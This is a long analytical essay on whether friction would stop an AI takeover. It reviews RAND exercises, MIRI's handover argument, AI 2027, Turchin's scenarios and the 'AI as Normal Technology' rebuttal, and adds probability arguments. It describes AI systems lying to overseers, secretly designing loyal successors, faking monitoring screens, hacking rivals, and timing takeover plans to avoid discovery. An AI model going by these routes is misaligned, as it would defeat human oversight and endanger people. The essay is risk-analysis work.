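*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise designed to explore how officials would respond to an AI outside human control. RAND ran it four times, starting in the spring of 2025, with current and former officials and policy analysts playing the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack through vehicles, drones and public utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack and have spread around the world, taking over factories.

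In the first round, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for further moves around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could hardly do both. They found a few steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications, but they judged that the government was poor at shutting down selected machines and had no plan for doing so. By the second round, many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible.

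The designers had decided that the AI would already be everywhere by then, so the exercise isn't evidence of how likely that is. Its warning about blame is better supported. Even in the Hugging Face case, where the owner of the agents was helping and had its own records, it took four days after the victim's announcement to find out who was responsible.

Emergency preparations for losing control of an AI are thin. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no agreement on which warning signs matter most and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI has gained control of many resources before anyone detects it. They recommend regular drills, whistleblower protection and tracking of computing power, and suggest that governments consider requiring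 companies to report incidents.

Some of this work has begun. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warnings on five levels of seriousness. Measurable harm is one sign of level four, and at level five corrective measures no longer work. A scale like this might have helped the staff on duty in June, if someone had also told them what their colleagues saw in May. China issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports an early 2025 survey of 24 American experts, who had limited optimism about most US legal and policy measures and grew more sceptical with each round of questions.

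If an AI had already spread around the world, the remaining options would be drastic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

One way to stop the AI would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and data centres often have similar protection. The power grid would probably suffer more than the AI's computers, and people would need the grid to fight back. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

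Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and coordinate, but the internet has few central points to attack. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its basic directory of names have their headquarters in the United States, so the US government might be able to close the directory. After a day, most people would be unable to find websites, but an AI could keep using the numerical addresses behind the names. Physically cutting the connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. A shutdown would also disrupt hospitals, banks and emergency services, and the AI would still be running on every machine it had reached.

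Vermeer's third option is to release other software against the AI. Some programs might multiply and take up computers the AI could otherwise use, while others would find its copies and delete them. The programs that delete copies could have whole data centres to themselves, whereas an escaped AI would have to rely on stolen machines. But to beat a capable opponent, they might need so much independence that people could lose control of them too. He thinks this option is more promising than the other two, though nobody has built such a tool.

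He concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should prepare joint responses before a crisis. His study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which are far cheaper and more likely to work while an AI is still in a few known places. But somebody has to order them, and that becomes harder when a hospital, a bank or an army depends on the data centre.

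## What if people hand over the physical capacity themselves?

In most takeover scenarios, the AI acquires computers, workers, weapons and robots secretly, and friction hurts it because it has to hide. Some proponents of these scenarios reply that it wouldn't need to hide. They say companies and governments will put AI in charge of factories, power grids and weapons because it is useful there, so an AI that wanted control could do good work and wait.

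### Handing over the keys

*Takeover Not Required*, a March 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the argument most plainly. MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, though the essay gives only its author's views.

In 2016 Google used a DeepMind system to cut the energy it used to cool its servers by 40 per cent. People soon take a saving like that for granted and design the next system around it, just as architects assume a building will have electricity. Buyers also want the best AI they can afford. So by the time a system is powerful enough to threaten everybody, it will probably already be running much of the economy.

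Competition then removes the human checks. The essay imagines two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One firm has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its AI blindly. If the AI trades better than people, the second firm earns far more, because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

Removing the AI also does more harm as people come to rely on it. If an AI helps a hospital save 200 patients a week instead of 100, taking it away looks like killing 100 people a week. The author therefore calls a coordinated shutdown a "fabricated option", meaning a physically possible step that nobody should expect. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President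 Hoover settled for a voluntary dimming of lights.

People will accept more in an emergency than for a tribute, as the essay admits. In early 2020 many governments closed schools, shops and borders within weeks, at enormous cost. But covid was already filling hospitals, and even then people argued bitterly about the closures. A well-behaved AI gives people no comparable reason to act.

An AI that people have given physical capacity doesn't need to find sellers, bribe helpers or disguise its purchases. It still depends on people wherever they do the physical work, and the essay deliberately leaves out how it would build a base of its own. The argument therefore does much better at explaining how an AI might come to run a power grid than how it would keep the grid once the owners wanted it back.

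### The takeover in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* fills that gap with a story. In late 2027, researchers at the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, find that their best system, Agent-4, has been lying to them. China is only a few months behind, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 wins people over through ordinary office politics and lobbying. It gives excellent advice, trades favours and rarely breaks a rule. *AI 2027* says the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is a modest assumption, given how well today's models already persuade people in writing. By the end of 2027, members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders are talking to it for hours a day. It could attempt a coup, but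 it waits because people might still manage to switch it off. *AI 2027* describes this as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control.

In 2028 Agent-5 tells the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Commanders who dislike taking humans out of decisions do it anyway, and both countries set up the special economic zones that soon produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both nations but which the AIs have secretly designed to serve themselves. It runs the world well, and people trust it more with every week without a betrayal, until it kills them in mid-2030.

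The AI in *AI 2027* faces hardly any of the frictions in Karnofsky's scenario, because investors, governments and workers help it willingly. According to the scenario's summary, getting itself deployed everywhere is not very difficult because "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways". Construction still takes years, and the AI has to keep deceiving its overseers until it has enough robots. Weaker AIs flag some of Agent-4's lies, and the safety team writes urgent memos, but the company ignores them.

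The scenario's outcome depends on how ten committee members vote. In its other ending, OpenBrain slows down. Outside researchers join the project and switch to a type of AI whose reasoning people can read, which lets them catch bad intentions as they appear. Humanity survives, although a small committee ends up with power over everyone else.

### One country first

Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk, tries to construct a takeover scenario that doesn't require superintelligence or nanotechnology. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, he describes an AI that takes over one country, builds robots there and then attacks the rest of the world.

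The AI might gain control of a government by secretly advising a politician who wins an election, running an electronic government system, or staging a military coup. Turchin doubts that an army would knowingly put an AI in charge of nuclear weapons, because the people responsible for them are very cautious and would fear hacking. But an AI that controlled a government would control that government's weapons too. Robots would then build more robots, including humanoids to operate machines made for people. Turchin guesses that this might take about a year and expects chip factories to be the hardest part. The AI's attack would combine several engineered diseases, nuclear strikes and swarms of drones.

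A state has land, electricity, money and police, so an AI that captured one would solve many of its problems. Turchin thinks the AI would still have to rule in secret through human puppets, since other countries might attack if they knew it was in control. Meanwhile, rival AIs could take over other countries.

He also wants the robot industry to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, preferably underground. This is hard to believe, because nobody could hide such an industry and even Binder's fully automated economy doubles only about once a year. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the world's output would need more than three years to reach that size, and one with a hundredth nearly seven. The plan looks more plausible for a country so strong that others wouldn't dare attack it, or for an AI that could win with far fewer robots.

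In a related story, an AI borrows the method of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant while showing the technicians false readings. The AI advises one company and secretly hacks its competitors, installing copies of itself in their systems. People believe they have several independent AIs, but the same AI controls all of them. America, China and Russia adopt its robots in their industries and armies, and the AI controls what their monitoring screens show.

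The handover could take 20 years without harming the AI's plan, so showing that robots spread slowly would not refute the scenario. But the AI would have to deceive every inspector in every country the whole time. Stuxnet fooled the staff of one plant, but it spread to other computers and security researchers found it in 2010.

| Version | Who supplies the factories and robots | What becomes easy | What stays hard |
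|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Businesses and public services | Money, access, permission | Keeping control when owners object |
| *AI 2027* | Two governments in an arms race, and their investors | Factories, weapons, workers | Waiting for construction while fooling the overseers |
| Turchin | One captured state | Land, electricity, police | Making chips; avoiding discovery and attack from abroad |
| Stuxnet story | All the great powers | Waiting | Hacking every rival and faking the evidence for years |

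### One software update away

Robots that people have bought and trust might also attack them. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), describes a hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of fuel tanks while other vehicles block the roads and locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of the country's container traffic. Repairs might be slow, because robots could by then have replaced many of the workers who knew how to do them.

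Most of today's robots would be of little use as a military force, since vacuum cleaners are by far the largest group. The RAND team is more worried about future robots that can move freely, handle objects and run an advanced AI on board. They recommend giving each robot only the abilities its job requires, and letting it accept updates only when it is parked and plugged into an authorised charging station. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and they think few restrictions, if any, would have no economic cost.

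Wired updates defend well against an intruder but do little against an AI that the manufacturer has asked to write the update, because the company itself would approve the file and send it to the charging stations. Vermeer and colleagues suggest forbidding advanced AI from creating robot control software without human authorisation and supervision. The robots' safety would then depend on how careful the supervisor is, and the supervisor would be under pressure to approve updates quickly.

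### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known answer to these stories in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world gradually and under human control.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates inventing an AI method from building a useful product with it, and both from getting organisations to change how they work. The last stage can take decades. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors had still done little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Driverless cars needed more than two decades of development, because mistakes on the road can kill people.

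Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that capabilities may keep growing indefinitely. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will get power somehow, so they try to give it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from getting power. An organisation can limit what each system may access, make its actions reversible, audit it, watch for unusual behaviour and install cut-outs that stop it automatically. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that controlling AI without first giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

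Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to weed out dangerous systems, because an AI has to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone gives it important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because somebody had asked for them quickly would never be given more important work. This is a good answer to the risk that an AI misunderstands its instructions, but not to the scenario in *AI 2027*, where the AI understands them perfectly and behaves well in order to be given more important jobs. They call such deception an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it, but detection only helps if the detecting system is honest and somebody acts on its warnings.

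They also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. That may be true, but handing over a factory to an AI that runs it more cheaply is in the owner's interest, at least for the first few years.

### Do the checks survive competition?

Narayanan and Kapoor's controls would have to withstand the financial pressure in MIRI's example of trading firms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each firm's AI recommends 5,000 trades a day and each trade earns $100 on average. Ten analysts who spend ten minutes on each trade can approve 480 in an eight-hour day. A firm that checks every trade therefore earns $48,000 a day, while a firm that checks none earns $500,000. Over 250 trading days the difference is $113 million, so checking every trade pays only if it prevents losses of at least that much.

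Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such checks won't last. They write that a person who must approve everything either starts approving without checking or loses out to a less safe competitor. The firm could instead make all 5,000 trades and have its analysts examine a random 480 afterwards. If one trade in a hundred were faulty, the analysts would find about five a day and could correct the system. But a single disastrous trade would escape the sample nine times out of ten. The firm needs an automatic limit, such as a maximum trade size, to guard against that.

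Financial markets have adopted limits of this kind. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading probably contributed to a sudden fall in share prices, regulators let automated trading continue but introduced circuit breakers to halt trading.

The history of driverless cars also suggests that careless firms don't always win. Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry. Cruise took more risks and lost its licence, and Uber, which was notoriously lax about safety, had to sell its driverless car unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety partly explains each outcome.

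They give social media as a case where competition and regulation worked poorly. TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond, partly because it is very hard to prove what harm an algorithm has done. After a car crash, investigators know which company to blame. An AI that behaves well while it waits for power causes no such accidents, so competition and regulation would probably restrain it about as poorly as they restrained social media.

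### How much have people handed over?

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Systems have improved a great deal since then. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that there was growing evidence that AI agents could do certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help. A paper they wrote with others, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

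Working hours are a poor measure of control, though. A single AI that ran a national power grid would hardly show up in them.

The evidence from infrastructure is mixed. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the drawbacks. Google moved faster with its cooling system. At first the AI only made recommendations, but by 2018 Google was letting it adjust the cooling directly, within limits set by operators, who could take back control. Google's experience supports MIRI's claim that a human check can disappear quickly, and also Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that other safeguards can replace it.

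Slow adoption can also be careless. American hospitals used a tool from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms.

The largest gap in the critics' case is military AI. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave it out, saying that it involves secret capabilities and needs a deeper analysis of its own. Yet the arms race drives the handover in *AI 2027*, and delay has harsher consequences in war than in any market. Some drones in Ukraine already steer themselves through the last part of an attack, because jamming can cut the pilot's signal. That is a long way from giving an AI command of an army, but it shows how an enemy can make a human check too great a disadvantage to keep.

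Slow adoption protects people better against a voluntary handover than against a cyberattack. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. But a power grid's engineers, managers and regulators would have to come to trust an AI before they gave it control, and that takes time.

### What counts as a warning?

In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors had by late 2025 joined Narayanan and Kapoor in saying that nobody should give current AIs autonomous control of critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons and government decisions. They also agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if systems that match the best humans at nearly everything came into use within the next decade. Kokotajlo's group thought this more likely than not, with median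 dates between 2030 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted it, because they thought such a system could only develop through long experience in the real world.

The two sides disagree about how soon AI will be good enough that people are tempted to break the rule both sides support, and about whether institutions will resist that temptation. This disagreement doesn't depend on whether an AI could secretly rent servers or bribe a technician. MIRI's author expects institutions to give in. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to keep control because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable, but that reason gets weaker as AI gets more reliable.

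A gradual handover gives people more time than a sudden attack would, but fewer warnings they know how to recognise, because an AI that openly runs a factory for its owner only has to hide its intentions. In *AI 2027*, two and a half years pass between the last good chance to keep control and the first killings, and life improves for most of that time. The useful warning comes earlier, when researchers catch Agent-4 lying, and people have only about two months after the vote to change course.

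If adoption takes decades, as it did with electricity, people will see many more failures while they can still respond easily. Even then, each year that the AI works well makes it harder to remove. A hospital or a power company could test how dependent it has become by switching its AI off for a day and seeing whether the staff can still do the work.

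## Do delays and risks at each step add up to failure?

Critics often argue that an AI might get past any one of these obstacles but would have to get past all of them. To use invented numbers, if a takeover needs six steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success regardless of the others, the chance that all six succeed is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. If each step has a 95 per cent chance, the overall chance is about 74 per cent.

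The steps of a real plan probably affect each other. For example, every step might depend mainly on whether the AI can deceive people for years. If there is an 80 per cent chance that it can, and an AI that can do so nearly always succeeds at every step, the whole plan has a nearly 80 per cent chance of success, however many steps it has.

The correct method uses conditional probability. It multiplies the chance that the first step succeeds by the chance that the second succeeds if the first did, then by the chance that the third succeeds if the first two did, and so on. An AI that has fooled banks and landlords for two years is probably good at fooling people, so it has a better than average chance of fooling the next official. Success can also make later steps harder, since an AI that has hired 500 people could be exposed by any of them.

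### Nate Silver and Donald Trump

In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* cites this forecast as a warning. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass, including closer scrutiny and the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, and gave him at best an even chance at each. Six even chances multiply to 1.6 per cent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers for the last two implied a 25 per cent chance, but prediction markets gave him 75 per cent.

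Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy, and it combines several mistakes. People don't change their minds enough when they imagine the early stages going well. If Trump got through the first four stages, Silver's picture of him was probably wrong, and the last two should have looked much easier. People also forget that some stages can be skipped, as Trump skipped the last one by collecting enough delegates to avoid a convention fight. And they tend to give each stage a moderate probability, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages.

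A critic of takeover scenarios could lower the estimated chance of success without noticing, just by dividing a step into smaller ones. Suppose renting a server seems 90 per cent likely to work. If the critic divides it into finding a provider, opening an account, passing an identity check, paying and renewing, and gives each of those a 90 per cent chance, the overall chance falls to 59 per cent without any new evidence about renting servers.

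Critics can also count one obstacle several times. They might list "the AI needs technicians", "the AI can't repair its own machines" and "the technicians might talk" as separate problems, although reliable repair robots would solve all three. Vague steps are a problem for both sides, because nobody can sensibly assign a number to "gain control of infrastructure" without knowing whether it means one power station or a continent's grid, and whether the owners object.

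*The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports Silver's explanation that his percentages were "subjective odds." He did not use a statistical model because the modern nomination process goes back only to 1972 and the records are patchy. Forecasters of AI takeover have no past cases, so their numbers for each step are also subjective odds.

Yudkowsky goes too far when he concludes that nobody should use the method. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct if the probabilities are right, and events with a 2 per cent chance do sometimes happen. Breaking a plan into steps also makes it harder for a proponent to skip the difficult ones. The method is safer when forecasters are willing to give an easy step a 99 per cent chance.

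### How many routes are there?

Several plans that would each probably fail may still be dangerous together. If an AI has three independent routes to takeover, each with a 26 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 60 per cent. Showing that one route won't work, such as building a nanofactory, therefore doesn't rule out another, such as factory owners willingly putting an AI in charge of their factories.

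But the routes may share a step. Suppose all three need a supply of working chips, and the AI has a 50 per cent chance of keeping that supply. Each route still has a 26 per cent chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 45 per cent, and adding more routes could never raise it above 50.

Nate Soares of MIRI considers disaster the default outcome, one that can come about in many ways and be avoided in few. In 2022 he put the chance that advanced AI would cause ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90 per cent. He thinks many things must go right for us to survive. An AI developer must have enough time to make its system safe, its staff must notice the dangers, its managers must listen to the staff, and governments must not get in the way.

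Soares recognises that he could be making Silver's mistake in reverse. He answers that the items on his list are connected, because they all depend on how competently people deal with AI. Listing more problems therefore can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that he has misjudged that competence. He thinks the response to covid gives little reason for hope.

His list concerns whether people will build a safe AI and use it well, and barely covers whether an unsafe one could win. One reader complained that Soares treated the AI's victory as nearly certain without even stating it as a premise. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) partly answers this, arguing that an AI that can do science and engineering would need only one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, to outperform people quickly. But most friction critics already accept that the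 AI may be more intelligent than people. They want to know how it would get machines, materials and helpers, and having several ways to become intelligent doesn't explain that.

People who list routes to takeover can also overestimate the total risk. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that many slightly generous estimates add up. Suppose there are ten routes, at most one of which can happen, and each really has a 1 per cent chance. Somebody who guesses 5 per cent for each will arrive at a total of 50 per cent instead of 10. According to the post, people rarely do this sum. More often, they say that there are many routes and leave the impression that the total must be high.

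"The AI will find a way" is a shorter version of the same argument. It is a fair reply to a critic who has blocked one route and ignored the others, but a poor one when the critic has found something that every route needs. If a proponent answers every objection this way, no evidence could count against the claim.

### Putting numbers on the steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known step-by-step estimate in a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power. He listed the steps that would have to happen by 2070 for such systems to cause an existential catastrophe, and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

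| Step, by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AIs that plan and understand their strategic position, and can afford to | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe ones seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
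| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Friction matters most in the fifth step, which is close to what takeover means here. Someone sure that friction would never stop an AI could raise that step to 100 per cent, which would increase the final figure from about 5 to 13 per cent. Someone who thought friction would stop nine attempts in ten would lower the final figure to 1.3 per cent. So people who agree with Carlsmith about everything else could still differ tenfold because of friction. The fifth step also assumes that AIs have already done a trillion dollars of damage. To do that, they would have had to overcome a good deal of friction, although people would also know that they were under attack.

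Critics of the report have noted that the same beliefs can affect several of its steps. Someone who expects AI to improve in sudden jumps, for example, will probably think both that safe systems are hard to build and that unsafe ones could win. Suppose sudden progress has a 50 per cent chance, and the third and fifth steps each have a 70 per cent chance if it happens and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. Each step then has an average chance of 40 per cent, as in Carlsmith's table. Multiplying the averages gives a 16 per cent chance of both, but the correct figure is 25 per cent, which would raise his total to 8 per cent. Carlsmith did ask for conditional probabilities, so he made this mistake only if he didn't raise the fifth one enough.

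*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive. Scientists might never manage to build extremely powerful AI, governments might ban it, its goals might turn out to be harmless, or people might reliably catch and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. An optimist who gives each a 90 per cent chance of working, given that the earlier ones failed, puts the risk at one in 10,000. Giving each an even chance puts it at 6.25 per cent, and a pessimist who gives each 10 per cent puts it at 66 per cent. The philosophers think the optimist's numbers are too confident and that the risk is significant, say at least 5 per cent.

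Their list doesn't treat friction separately, because they define an extremely powerful AI as one with the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. If friction had a 50 per cent chance of stopping even such an AI, all three figures would be halved. In the closest story on their list, every attempt by a powerful AI to destroy us happens to fail. They expect an attempt to succeed eventually over the few thousand years they consider. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed is 64 per cent. Their estimates are also of destruction rather than takeover, and they don't count it as destruction if AIs govern people but leave them free in their private lives.

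With so little evidence, a single number may mislead. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that definitely has a star on one side and might have one on each of three others. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and nobody can narrow that range without seeing the other sides. Similarly, if a plan had six steps and we knew only that each had a 50 to 90 per cent chance of success, the whole plan's chance would be between 1.6 and 53 per cent. Most honest estimates of a takeover plan's chance would probably have a range about that wide.

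### What happens after a failed attempt?

Attempts are unlikely to be independent, because people learn from them. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, bases an argument on this in *The bullseye framework*. The name refers to two targets that AI development might hit: an AI that doesn't want to kill or enslave everyone, and an AI that could conquer the planet. Titotal wants development to hit the first target before the second.

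| | Doesn't want to dominate | Wants to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| **Unable to** | Flawed tool | Warning shot |
| **Able to** | Friendly superman | Extinction or enslavement |

An AI that wants to take over but can't may try anyway, particularly if it expects a newer AI with different goals to overtake it. It fails, and people respond with more research, money and monitoring. Titotal expects AI to remain incapable of takeover for a very long time. All complex software has bugs, and developers will mostly fix the ones that affect an AI's ordinary work, not those that would only hinder a takeover. A takeover plan would also contain steps that no computer can work out in advance. The AI would have to experiment, which takes time, allows for bad luck and may reveal the plan.

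One reader replied that an AI's ordinary work might be good practice for taking over, because companies want AIs that can plan strategy, persuade people, break into computers and run large organisations. Another said that if one AI fails to take over, people will build a more capable one. Titotal answered that a failed attempt changes what the next AI faces, so people keep winning as long as the difficulty of takeover grows faster than AIs' abilities.

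Made-up numbers can illustrate the reply. If the first attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and each failure halves the chance of the next, the chance that any attempt succeeds never exceeds about 19 per cent, however many follow. If people learn nothing from the failures and the chance stays at 10 per cent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

OpenAI tightened its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so people learn something from failures. But its staff had let the tests continue after an alarm in June. People mainly learn from a failed attack to watch for similar ones, which may not help much against an AI that does its work well and waits. Titotal's argument is therefore strongest if impatient AIs act first and later ones need similar methods.

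### How much time can faster thinking save?

Proponents of takeover scenarios often point out that an AI could think far faster than a person. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl explained that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share, while the rest takes as long as before. By the same reasoning, if a share *p* of a project becomes *s* times faster, the new duration is the old one multiplied by (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*.

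Suppose a five-year project consists of three years of thinking and two of building, testing and waiting. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the three years shrink to 11 days, but the project still takes just over two years. Making thinking instant would save only another 11 days. The result depends heavily on how much of the project is thinking. If thinking took up 95 per cent of the five years, the same 100-fold speed-up would cut the project to less than four months.

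Amdahl's law treats a project as a series of tasks done one at a time. In real projects people do several tasks at once, so planners look for the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that takes the longest. An imaginary project to develop a new device might look like this.

| Task | Months | Can start after |
|---|---|---|
| Plan a laboratory | 2 | At once |
| Build the laboratory | 10 | The plan |
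| Hire and train staff | 6 | At once |
| Design the device | 8 | At once |
| Test it in four rounds | 8 | Laboratory, staff and design are ready |
| Manufacture it | 6 | The tests |

The critical path takes 26 months and consists of planning and building the laboratory, testing, and manufacturing. An AI that could think instantly would eliminate the two months of planning and the eight months of design, a quarter of all the work. But this would shorten the project by only two months, to 24, because design is not on the critical path.

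The AI would save more time by changing the plan. If it rented an existing laboratory, it would only have to wait six months for staff, and the project would take 20 months. If it also ran all four rounds of tests at once, the project would take 14 months. But it would then depend on a landlord, need four sets of equipment and be unable to use the results of one round to improve the next. So the strongest reason to think intelligence could shorten a takeover is that the AI might find a better plan, and its speed of thought matters less.

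Extra copies of an AI can help with any work that can be divided. A thousand copies could negotiate with a thousand suppliers in one afternoon or watch every machine in a factory. But if the design of one test depends on the result of another, they still have to wait for that result, and they add physical labor only if there are idle workers or robots for them to direct.

### What does delay cost?

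Each extra month gives people another chance to discover the plan. If that chance is 2 per cent a month, the total chance of discovery is about 22 per cent after one year and 52 per cent after three. If only half of discoveries lead to an effective response, and the AI otherwise carries on as before, the chance that people have stopped the plan after three years is about 30 per cent.

A shorter plan isn't always safer for the AI. If the chance of discovery is 2 per cent a month, it adds up to 41 per cent over the 26-month project and 25 per cent over the 14-month version. But the faster version orders more equipment and involves a landlord. If that doubles the monthly chance to 4 per cent, the total for the faster version rises to 44 per cent, slightly higher than for the slower one.

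The risk of discovery also changes how much an AI gains from having several routes. In the next table, each route takes three years and has a 26 per cent chance of working if nobody discovers it. The chance of discovery is 2 per cent a month, and people are assumed to always respond effectively.

| Plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One route, no risk of discovery | 26% |
| Three routes at once, no risk of discovery | 60% |
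| One route, with a risk of discovery | 13% |
| Three routes at once; a discovery ends only that route | 33% |
| Three routes at once; any discovery ends all of them | 7% |

If any discovery ends the whole plan, trying three routes at once is worse for the AI than trying one. Proponents who count routes usually leave this out. The result would change if the AI could try the routes openly, as in a voluntary handover, or if people failed to connect their discoveries, as happened at first after the Hugging Face breach.

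The constant 2 per cent is a simplification too. Suppose it is equally likely that people are watching closely, with a 4 per cent monthly chance of discovery, or that nobody is watching. The average monthly chance is still 2 per cent at the start, but the chance of discovery within three years is only 38 per cent, because waiting carries no risk for the AI if nobody is watching. An AI that had gone three years undetected would also have good reason to think it was safe. Critics who multiply a monthly risk over many years are therefore assuming that people are in fact watching and will keep doing so.

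### Did friction divide the forecasters?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes their eight weeks of reading, forecasting and argument. Of the 11 sceptics, nine were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, and two were experts on the subject. The 11 worried participants were all experts recommended by the study's funder and others in the effective altruism movement.

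At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25 per cent. At the end, the figures were 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap. They also agreed that AI would very likely outperform people at most economically useful thinking by 2100.

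Rosenberg and colleagues list four main disputes that remained between the sceptics and the worried participants, two of which concern friction: whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and whether society would respond adequately. Sceptics wrote that the logistics would be enormous even with new weapons, and that an AI would need physical abilities as well as intelligence. One mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 people that outsiders can reach only by air or sea. The same sceptic also argued that there are "many steps" between today and extinction and that several are unlikely, which is the kind of reasoning Yudkowsky warns against. The worried participants answered that an advanced AI could first change the world so that fewer people lived out of reach.

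The other two disputes were about how soon AI would far surpass people and how often it would develop dangerous goals. The study didn't measure how much each of the four disputes contributed. Robots seem to have mattered less to the sceptics than new lethal technologies did. Nine of the 11 sceptics said the outcome of a forecasting question about robotics would not change their estimate, but five of the seven who answered a question about new lethal technologies said progress in that area would worry them.

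The question most likely to bring the groups together was whether testers would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. If they did, the median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Even so, the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups. AI has gone some way towards meeting this condition in tests of self-replication since 2023, though the test environments were simplified or deliberately weakened.

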